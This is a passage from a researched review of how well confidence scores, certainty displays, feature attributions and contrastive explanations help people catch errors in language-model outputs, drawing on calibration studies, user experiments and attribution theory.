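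They tested this on models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters from several families, using four sets of questions, and measured confidence by how often a model's sampled answers agreed. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an older open model, and found that the chat version was also more sensitive to paraphrases of the question.

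Benchmark scoring adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. But some kinds of confidence can still be useful after post-training. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that post-trained models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities, and the best scores on ConfidenceBench came from post-trained models.

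That is fortunate for practitioners who use closed models, because they often can't get token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google returned them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic has never returned them for Claude. OpenAI has dropped them for its reasoning models. As a result, *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) could not run any of its 13 methods that depend on a model's internals on the three leading closed models it tested.

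Token probabilities are similarly scarce on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many providers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of the 710 OpenRouter access points that replied (23%) returned token probabilities. These gave between 5 and 20 probabilities per position, which is plenty for a "yes" or "no" label but allows only an approximate entropy.

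With a closed model, the data scientist can use only stated confidence and agreement among samples. Stated confidence costs almost nothing extra, while sampling each abstract ten times takes 200,000 calls instead of 20,000. Developers offer little help in choosing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

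### What people do with a certainty display

Even an informative score has to be communicated to the person who uses it. In all the experiments on this, participants dealt with single outputs. They accepted or rejected an answer, rated how likely it was to be right, or corrected it. No experiment asked them to estimate what share of a model's outputs was correct.

An early experiment used a simple predictive model whose probabilities were known to be well calibrated. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), 72 crowd workers predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They made their own prediction, received the model's advice, and then chose between the two. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. They chose the model's prediction more often than participants who couldn't see that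 figure when it was above eight, but the display made little difference when it was lower.

This was a sensible response, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate. The participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, and the people the model was unsure about were hard for the participants to predict too. The same could happen with the abstracts, since a red label helps only if the reader can do better than the model.

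Users of language models usually see prose without a confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports how much of the models' confidence people pick up. The 301 participants, recruited online, each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

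The models' token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their real confidence. They then selected the cases where the wording happened to match the token probabilities. In those cases, participants' ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result is encouraging, but it only simulates a confidence display, because no participant saw wording that matched throughout. Participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too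 little to replace an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

This study comes closest to testing how people judge overall accuracy, because the average of a person's ratings implies an estimate of it. On the multiple-choice questions, those estimates were too high. But Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, which lowered the models' accuracy to between 50% and 63%. Some participants may have based their ratings on experience with easier questions.

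#### Hedges and highlighted words

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Most of them also saw an AI system's answer to each question, and four of the eight answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the AI answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

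| Group | Participants' answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

The gain was statistically significant for first-person hedges but not for impersonal ones. Without hedges, participants got only 33% of the questions right when the AI was wrong, a false acceptance rate of 67%. In the first-person group, the false acceptance rate was about 56% for unhedged wrong answers and 48% for hedged ones.

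Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random to right and wrong answers, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were right. Distrust alone can't explain the gain in judging accuracy, because half of the answers were wrong and doubting all of them more would have left accuracy unchanged. Participants must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, most likely by checking more. Those in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. An experiment can therefore find that a certainty display improves people's judgement even if the score behind it is uninformative.

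Wording also has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A practitioner who converts confidence scores into phrases therefore also affects how many answers users accept.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) is a newer study of displays like HELMET's. Its 192 participants had a degree, some familiarity with data analysis and experience with language models, but did not work in medicine, which makes them a fair match for a data scientist reading cardiology abstracts. The participants judged eight medical answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong. One group saw no certainty information. The others saw words shaded by token probability, a diagram with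 a stated confidence for each step of the argument, or one stated confidence for the whole answer.

None of the displays made participants' answers significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without a display, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with a single score. Shaded words raised participants' acceptance of the model's correct answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, and of its wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The two increases are almost equal, so they cancel out. Participants who saw the diagram opened links to sources for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and they did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram seemed so clear that participants felt no need for outside checks.

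The researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of their confidence scores, because real scores are often too high. So the result applies to displays that practitioners can easily build today, and better scores might have helped. Each display also used a different kind of score or picture, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference.

#### Programmers and the tokens they need to fix

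Vasconcelos and colleagues tested certainty highlights on 30 technology company employees who could program in Python, a group closer to practitioners. Each participant did three short tasks, with up to ten minutes per task, starting from flawed code written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. In one task, the code had no highlights. In another, the highlights marked tokens with a probability below about 0.69. In the third, they marked tokens that a programmer would probably have to change. The researchers chose these tokens by having nine other programmers repair the same code beforehand and highlighting whatever at least four out of six had edited.

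| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with highlights of likely edits than with low-probability highlights. The differences in tests passed look large but could be due to chance. Low-probability highlights were no better than no highlights on any measure.

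A coding task to convert a number to base 7 shows why. The programmer only had to delete a stray "0" to pass the tests. The likely-edit highlights marked only that "0". The probability highlights missed it and marked "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. Like "enrolled" in the trial summary, these words came at points where the text could have continued in several ways.

The comparison makes highlighting likely edits look better than it would in practice, because the edits came from people who had already repaired the same code. A working tool would have to predict edits to code nobody has fixed yet, perhaps from records of programmers' past changes, and it would make mistakes. But the experiment shows that programmers can use highlights that point to errors, and that this model's token probabilities did not provide such highlights.

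## Feature attribution: what highlighted input words reveal about errors

Feature attribution highlights words in the model's input, whereas the highlights that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested marked words in its output. If "placebo" is highlighted when the model answers "yes", the data scientist has a clue to why the model gave that label. Whether the clue helps them judge if the label is right depends largely on what they already know about clinical trials.

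### Three ways to compute the scores

Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For the abstract labeller, *S* is the logit of "yes", and attribution methods divide *S* among the words of the abstract.

The cheapest method is gradient times input. The model represents each input token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient for one of these numbers is the rate at which *S* would change if that number changed slightly. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

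attribution of token *i* = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ,

where *x*ᵢⱼ is the *j*th number in the embedding of token *i*. If an embedding had only two numbers, 0.5 and −1.0, with gradients of 2.0 and 0.4, the attribution would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the scores for every token. But gradients describe only very small changes. If an abstract contains several words that would each be enough for a firm "yes", *S* may have levelled off, and then all of them can get scores near zero.

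Integrated gradients reduce this problem by measuring the gradient at many points between a baseline input, often one with every embedding set to zero, and the real input. With *b* as the baseline,

attribution of token *i* = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢⱼ − *b*ᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of steps. The attributions then add up, apart from rounding, to the difference between the scores for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

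Shapley values also have it. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to text, software removes words and runs the model again. If *v*(*K*) is the score when only the words in set *K* remain, and *n* is the number of words, then

attribution of word *i* = Σ [ |*K*|! (*n* − |*K*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*K* and *i*) − *v*(*K*) ],

summed over all sets *K* that leave out word *i*. This is the average amount that the word adds to the score, over every order in which someone could put the words back.

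Suppose that only three words in an abstract affect the "yes" score, and that removing them in every combination gives these invented results:

| Words left in the abstract | Score for "yes" |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.2 |
| "patients" | 0.4 |
| "placebo" | 1.1 |
| "placebo", "patients" | 1.3 |
| "randomised" | 2.4 |
| "randomised", "patients" | 2.6 |
| "randomised", "placebo" | 2.7 |
| All three | 2.9 |

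The three words can be put back in six orders. "Placebo" adds 0.9 to the score in the three orders where it comes before "randomised", but only 0.3 in the three where it comes after, because the two words partly duplicate each other. Its average contribution is 0.6. The same calculation gives 1.9 for "randomised" and 0.2 for "patients". The three contributions add up to 2.7, the difference between the baseline score of 0.2 and the full score of 2.9.

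Testing every combination of words takes eight runs of the model for three words, but over a million for twenty. Practical tools therefore test only a sample of the combinations, as the popular SHAP methods do, or treat whole phrases as single units. LIME, a similar method introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, removes words at random, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as attributions.

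### The correct label is not in the calculation

These formulas use a model, an abstract and a baseline, but not the correct label. Suppose the abstract with the three words describes the protocol of a planned trial. If the publisher counts protocols as trials, the model's "yes" is correct. If the publisher later stops counting them, the same "yes" becomes an error. The contributions are still 1.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so a display of them looks the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

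The total of the attributions doesn't reveal an error either. A difference of 2.7 shows that the words raised the model's score for "yes" a good deal, which is closer to what a certainty display shows. Averaging the attributions over all 20,000 abstracts might show that "randomised" is the most influential word in the collection, but not how often the labels it influences are right.

### What an informed reader can find

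Attributions can still expose an error to someone who knows which words ought to matter. Suppose the labeller answers "yes" for a paper on Mendelian randomisation and the attribution shows "randomisation" in the darkest colour. A reader who knows that this method involves no trial will see that the label is wrong and why. Similarly, Ribeiro and colleagues could tell that "Posting" was a bad reason to assign a message to the atheism group. But a data scientist who has never heard of Mendelian randomisation would probably find the highlight reassuring.

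*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attribution tool, gives an example that depends on the same kind of knowledge. GPT-4o mini had to decide whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who refuses raw meat, and it correctly answered "no". To check whether it had done so for the right reason, a developer looked at the scores for whole sentences, and the two that mattered stood out. The developer then split them into phrases and found high scores for the parts saying that steak tartare was the only dish. This was a useful check on the model's reasons, but the developer could make it only because they already knew the answer and the facts it depended on.

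Highlights on words that look irrelevant are also weaker evidence of a fault in the model than they seem. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews research showing that Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and several other methods give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical association with the correct answer but can still make a model more accurate. For example, when a model identifies trials from their abstracts, long abstracts may contain more trial vocabulary simply because they contain more words. A model that corrects for length will be more accurate, even if length is unrelated to whether a paper reports a trial. The explanation may then highlight filler words, and a reader could mistake the length correction for a flaw.

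Sensible highlights can also accompany a wrong label. An editorial about how doctors should explain placebos to patients in randomised studies contains all three words from the example but reports no trial. If the model answers "yes", the highlights will fall on the words most people would expect to indicate a trial.

Highlights can also help by directing a reader to the right place. In the trial summary that gave 240 patients instead of 204, the attribution for "240" might well be highest on "204" in the abstract. The model would have used the right part of the text but copied it wrongly. A reader couldn't tell this from the score for "204", but could see the mismatch by following the highlight to that number.

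### When the output is a sequence

For a "yes" or "no" label, attribution software divides one score among the input tokens. A generated summary has a score for each of its tokens, so the software repeats the calculation at every step and produces a table with a column for each output token and a row for each token that came before it. For a 250-token abstract and the five-token summary "The trial enrolled 240 patients", the table contains 1,260 scores. A 300-token answer to the same abstract would produce nearly 120,000.

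*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". "Innovate" is the most important word for predicting "think", which has a probability of 0.5. Importance then shifts to the words of the idiom that the model has already produced, and "box" has a probability of 0.99. If a model writes out its reasoning before it labels an abstract, much of the attribution for the final "yes" could likewise fall on the reasoning. The data scientist would then have to trace the reasoning back to the abstract.

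To show one colour per input word, the tool has to add up or average each row, which can hide the influence that matters. For example, the influence of "204" on the token "240" becomes a small part of a total that also covers "The" and "trial". Users also have to choose which quantity to divide among the input words. Sarti and colleagues' toolkit, Inseq, can use a token's probability, the entropy at that step, or the difference between two possible outputs, among others.

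Sarti and colleagues also used attribution to check whether a small model had used the Wikipedia passages supplied with a question. The passages had little influence on part of the answer, which suggested that the model had memorised the information. The model still answered correctly when the passages were removed. An answer that doesn't draw on the supplied source may be worth checking, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

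*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, FeatureSHAP, which treats the whole output as one unit. It divides a programming prompt into meaningful pieces, such as a task description or a constraint. It then removes pieces in different combinations, has the model write new code each time, and measures how similar that code is to the original. This similarity replaces the score *v*(*K*) in the Shapley formula. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so it works with closed models. Grouping 200 tokens into eight pieces reduces the number of combinations from 2²⁰⁰ to 256.

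FeatureSHAP compares new outputs with the model's own first output, which may be wrong. Vitale and colleagues saw no need to run tests on the generated code, because explaining an output doesn't depend on whether it is correct. They also note that a low score for a requirement can mean either that the model ignored it, so the code may be faulty, or that the model produced the right code without needing it. Readers have to examine the code to tell which is the case.

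Boyle and colleagues' tool reduces each free-text response to a yes-or-no result. The user sets a test, such as whether the response contains "no", and the tool computes the share of ten responses that pass it for each combination of input pieces. If the user enters the correct answer as the test, the scores show which parts of the input lead the model towards that answer. The user has to know the correct answer already, because the tool has no other source for it.

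### Whether the scores match what the model relies on

A reader can catch a bad cue only if the attribution is faithful, meaning it reflects what the model relies on. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) tested faithfulness on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which are much smaller than the leading models. The tasks included classifying film reviews and writing biographies.

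Huang and Chan tested each method for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A method does well on sufficiency if the model's next-token probabilities stay about the same when it is given mainly the words with high scores. It does well on comprehensiveness if the probabilities change a lot when those words are removed. An earlier version of the test kept more words for methods with higher average scores. On film reviews, it kept an average of 80 words for randomly chosen scores and 18 for integrated gradients. The random scores did better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089, apparently because the model had more text. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that the test kept the same share of words for every method.

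After the correction, the attribution methods beat random scores slightly on sufficiency. On one model, their averages ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. The comprehensiveness results were worse. On one of the two models, gradient times input averaged 0.493, while integrated gradients and random scores both averaged 0.499. Most methods had an advantage only when the target share of words was above one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the tasks required a lot of context or the methods had ranked the top words wrongly. A wrong ranking at the top would be a serious defect in a display that highlights ten words in a 250-word abstract. The test also has a weakness, since blanking out embeddings gives the model inputs unlike normal text.

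FeatureSHAP did well in an easier test. Vitale and colleagues inserted an irrelevant sentence into each prompt, for example one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. The sentence should then score near zero. FeatureSHAP gave it an average score of 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 when scores were assigned at random. But a good result was likely, because FeatureSHAP works by removing pieces of the prompt and comparing outputs, and the researchers had kept only cases where removing the sentence from the full prompt changed nothing.

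In a harder version of the test, the irrelevant sentence came from another programming prompt. Vitale and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini estimate the scores by reading the prompt and output, without running the model under test. Its average score for the irrelevant sentence was between 0.014 and 0.031, compared with 0.009 to 0.035 for FeatureSHAP. FeatureSHAP gave exactly zero more often, but the similar averages mean a method can pass this test by recognising out-of-place text, without any information about how the model behaves.

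#### The impossibility theorems

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a model's score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

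Suppose someone wants to use an attribution to decide between two claims about a model, such as that its score rises when a feature increases slightly, or that it falls. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models for which the first claim is true, and specificity is the lowest over all models for which the second is true. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any decision rule that uses only the attributions,

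sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin also gives a sum of 1, so no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

An attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't determine whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's score. If a model with one feature has a score of 0.2 at the baseline and 2.9 at the actual input, completeness requires the attribution to be the difference, 2.7. Between those points, the score could rise steadily to 2.9, or it could rise to 5 and still be falling when it reaches 2.9. The attribution is 2.7 in both cases, but a small increase in the feature raises the score in the first and lowers it in the second.

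The proof requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models, like neural networks, is flexible enough to contain functions made of straight segments. The result does not apply to linear models, and it might not apply to a user who knows more about how the model behaves. It also concerns the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for many real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables, plain gradients and LIME could do better. None of these experiments used language models.

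As proved, the theorem covers embeddings, which are continuous, but not the removal of a whole word, which is either present or absent. A Shapley value can still mislead someone who wants to predict the effect of cutting a word. In the example, "placebo" has an attribution of 0.6, but removing it from the full abstract lowers the score by only 0.3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording what happens. The data scientist can delete "placebo" and run the labeller again. That would show how the model responds to the deletion, but neither this test nor the theorems address whether its label is correct.

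### How people used the highlights

Early user studies gave little sign that highlights help people catch errors. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) write in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this study showed explanations can mislead data scientists into trusting a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it. The evidence was participants' own ratings of their trust.

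Bansal and colleagues instead measured the decisions of 1,626 crowd workers on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. For the reviews, they chose 50 examples on which the model was right 84% of the time, close to people's accuracy without help. All the groups with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw the words that LIME rated most influential.

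On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the influential words reached 88%. The highlights did not significantly improve accuracy on the book reviews either. On the beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for the model's answer improved people's decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, as participants who saw highlights did about 5% better when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious, which may have taught participants to rely less on the model. (The law questions came with reasons written by a person, so they are not a test of attribution.)

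Unfaithful attributions can't fully explain these results. In one version of the display, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand. These phrases made people no more accurate than LIME's did, although they were more popular. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

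In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) studied question answering rather than classification. They showed 136 online participants short passages, each with a question and an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and believed that an AI had produced all eight. Some groups saw highlights computed from BERT, an older language model, using either integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Other groups saw highlights made by people.

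| What participants saw | Answers judged rightly |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (80.8%) |
| No highlights | 95 of 120 (79.2%) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (72.5%) |
| Highlights made by people | 92 of 128 (71.9%) |
| Only the answer highlighted | 86 of 120 (71.7%) |

The differences were not statistically significant, and with about 15 people in each group the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Across all groups, including those that saw written explanations, participants accepted 95% of the correct answers but also 48% of the incorrect ones, even though they had the source text in front of them.

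Participants found the highlights from integrated gradients less helpful than those made by people, and took longer over them, yet the group that saw them scored highest. Pafla and colleagues suggest that confusing highlights made people read the passage more carefully. They also found that participants who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately (a correlation of −0.38). Distrusting every answer can't explain this, because only half of the answers were wrong, as in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The less trusting participants may have checked more carefully. Or noticing errors may have lowered their trust, since participants rated it after the eight questions.

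Two newer studies used more recent language models and participants closer to practitioners, but they asked for opinions instead of measuring how well people found errors. Vitale and colleagues surveyed 37 people about FeatureSHAP. They describe the participants as practitioners, but recruited them through their own academic network, and about 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and 7 worked in industry. Each participant saw six examples of code or code summaries from GPT-4.1 nano, with the influential parts of the input highlighted. Participants rated whether the highlighting matched what they thought was important, helped them understand the output, and would help them accept, modify or reject it.

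Participants gave the highlights a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. They could not observe what the model had relied on, so the faithfulness rating shows only that the highlights matched their expectations. The usefulness rating is a prediction about their own decisions. No group worked without highlights, and Vitale and colleagues did not record whether anyone accepted faulty code.

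Boyle and colleagues' study had the same limitation. Ten people, six of them with machine learning experience, used the tool to create explanations. The experienced users rated the tool 5.8 out of 7 on average for helping them understand the language model, and the four novices rated it 6.3. Four experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones and preferred the human-made ones 64% of the time. They were asked to pick the explanation that best informed them about the model's reasoning and correctness, but nobody tested whether the explanations they chose helped them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

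Comments in the FeatureSHAP survey suggest how highlights might affect practitioners' work. One participant saw that the model had put little emphasis on part of the request and said this would lead to a better prompt. Another worried about overlooking problems in the unhighlighted parts: "I might mistakenly accept generated code".

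## Contrastive explanations: why this output and not another

Someone who asks why a model labelled an abstract "yes" usually means why "yes" rather than "no". Researchers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates two such questions: why the fact happened rather than the foil, and why the fact happened in one situation while something else happened in a similar one. For language models, software can answer the first by comparing the scores of two possible outputs to the same prompt, and the second by finding a slightly different prompt that gets a different response.

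### Subtracting the score of the alternative

A model that continues a sentence with "barking" has settled on a verb, on its "-ing" form, and on a meaning that suits the rest of the sentence. Ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of these in one set of scores. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separated them by explaining the gap between two tokens' scores. With gradient times input, the formula becomes

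contrastive attribution of token *i* = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ × ∂(*S*_produced − *S*_alternative)/∂*x*ᵢⱼ,

where *S*_produced is the logit of the token the model produced and *S*_alternative is the logit of a token that the user names. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so the result is the same as computing ordinary attributions for both tokens and subtracting one set from the other.

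Yin and Neubig's main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which Nelen later ran in HELMET. GPT-2 continued it with "barking". The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern Yin and Neubig describe.

| Input word | Score for "barking" | Score for "crying" | Score for "walking" | "Barking" rather than "crying" | "Barking" rather than "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
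| dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| from | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ordinary attribution would highlight "from", because an "-ing" form has to follow it. But "from" supports "crying" and "walking" as strongly as it supports "barking", so the subtraction removes it. The comparison with "crying" then highlights "dog", since dogs bark more than they cry, and the comparison with "walking" highlights "stop", since people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

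Yin and Neubig also built a contrastive version of erasure, which blanks out one input token at a time and measures how much the gap between the two scores shrinks. They tested their methods on sentences in which a known word settles a point of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Across 12 grammatical patterns, contrastive explanations generally picked out the deciding word better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers.

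The benefit seems to be smaller when a model has few outputs to choose from. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive and ordinary highlights on classification tasks. With only two labels, positive and negative, the highlights were almost identical (an agreement of 0.99, where 1 is perfect). With five medical occupations, both kinds matched the words people chose about equally well. The abstract labeller has two labels, so a contrastive display might add little to an ordinary one. It would at least remove words that raise the scores of "yes" and "no" alike, such as an instruction to answer with one or the other.

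### Editing the prompt until the response changes

The other form of explanation leaves the model's scores alone and changes the prompt. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, describe a method from IBM that looks for the smallest edit after which the response differs in some chosen way. In symbols, it looks for a new prompt *x* that

minimises *f*(*x*₀, *x*) subject to *g*(*x*₀, *y*₀, *y*) ≥ δ,

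where *x*₀ and *y*₀ are the original prompt and response, *y* is the response to *x*, *f* counts the edits, *g* scores the difference and δ is a threshold.

CELL splits the prompt into words or short runs of words. It masks one of these pieces and has a second, smaller language model fill the gap with new text. CELL then sends the edited prompt to the model under study and scores the response. If no score reaches the threshold, it keeps editing the most promising prompts. A simpler version, m-CELL, tries every piece in turn, which takes too many calls on long documents, so CELL limits the number of calls.

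In one example, someone asked Llama 3.1 8B about right-wing conservatism, and it replied that political trends are complex. When CELL cut "right-wing" from the question, the model gave the opposite answer. The explanation consists of both prompts and their responses. It shows the user that "right-wing" affected the answer, but not how the model used the word.

The user chooses the scoring function *g*, which can measure, for example, whether the new response contradicts the old one or is less helpful. CELL found edits that made the response less helpful for 88% to 95% of prompts about moral questions, and edits that produced a contradictory response for 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. The edits changed between 16% and 32% of the words on average. Luss and colleagues had a model judge compare CELL's edited prompts with those of a simpler method, but did not test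 whether the explanations helped people.

*ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that now includes CELL and offers four scoring functions: preference, contradiction, whether the original prompt still supports the new response, and difference in wording. None of them compares a response with a correct answer. Unlike contrastive attribution, CELL needs only the model's text, so it works with closed models.

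Randomness can make an explanation of this kind misleading. If the labeller outputs "yes" for an abstract on 70% of runs, a single "no" after an edit may be chance. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, therefore ask how an edit changes the probability that the output has some characteristic. Their method needs a separate classifier to detect the characteristic, and they assume a good enough one exists. Their case studies cover political leaning, toxicity and sentiment. Goethals and colleagues also mention fabricated content as a possible target, but a classifier that reliably detected fabrications would find those errors without an explanation.

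### What the person has to know already

The trial summary gave 240 patients when the abstract reported 204. With contrastive attribution, the data scientist would ask why the model wrote "240" rather than "204". But they would know to ask this only after comparing the summary with the abstract and finding the mistake. The explanation might still help them understand the mistake, for instance by showing that another number in the abstract made the model more likely to write "240". That could suggest a change to the prompt.

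A data scientist who hasn't found the mistake has no reason to pick 204. If they tried 250, the software would produce highlights explaining why the model preferred 240 to 250, and it would do the same for a correct number. The method explains the model's preference between any two tokens but doesn't show which of them, if either, is right.

With a "yes" or "no" label, the user can name the alternative without knowing the right answer, but still needs the right answer to judge the label. The labeller assigns probabilities of 0.83 to "yes" and 0.15 to "no", so their logits differ by about 1.7 (the natural logarithm of 0.83/0.15). Contrastive attribution divides this difference among the words. The difference is a measure of certainty and has the same limits as any other certainty score.

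Prompt editing has an advantage here because the data scientist can detect an error without knowing the correct label, as long as they know whether the edit should change it. Suppose CELL replaces "patients" with "participants" in an abstract, and the model's answer to whether the study is a trial changes from "yes" to "no". Both versions describe the same study, so one of the labels must be wrong, though the data scientist still has to read the abstract to find out which. If the edit replaces "randomised" with "observational", the label should change, so the change doesn't show whether either label is wrong. Prompt editing also misses the error when the model gives the same wrong label to every version.

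#### Letting the model supply the alternative

A tool could list the model's next most probable outputs, as some of Nelen's participants requested, so that users don't have to think of alternatives themselves. Recognising the right answer in a short list is easier than coming up with it. If "240" is the most probable token and "204" is the second, a reader who sees both numbers might well check the abstract again.

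But correct tokens have runners-up too. In the same summary, "enrolled" might come with "recruited" and "included", and a reader would have to look through alternatives for every word without knowing which ones matter. Sorting the words by how close the runner-up came would again rank them by the model's certainty, which would put the harmless "enrolled" ahead of "240". The list also can't help when the right answer isn't on it, which is likely when the model lacks the fact.

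When a model writes the prompt edit itself, the edit may not have the effect the model predicts. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then changed the details to try to reverse that prediction. The researchers gave the changed details to the model in a fresh session to check whether its prediction flipped.

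On the income data, the edits flipped the prediction 97% of the time on average, but they were much larger than necessary. On the house prices, OpenAI's o3 model often made extreme edits. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the data allowed in 46% of cases. Users would already expect such a house to be expensive, so the edit tells them very little about where the model's prediction changes. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest edit that would work, only 36% of the edits on the income data flipped the prediction.

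Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) studied ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on text classification and found that the larger ones were much more likely to write edits that flipped their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link with a model's general ability, but their tasks required exact numerical thresholds. Practitioners can run the model once more to check whether an edit changes the prediction, so they don't have to take the explanation on trust. A successful check confirms how the model behaves, but the original prediction may still be wrong.

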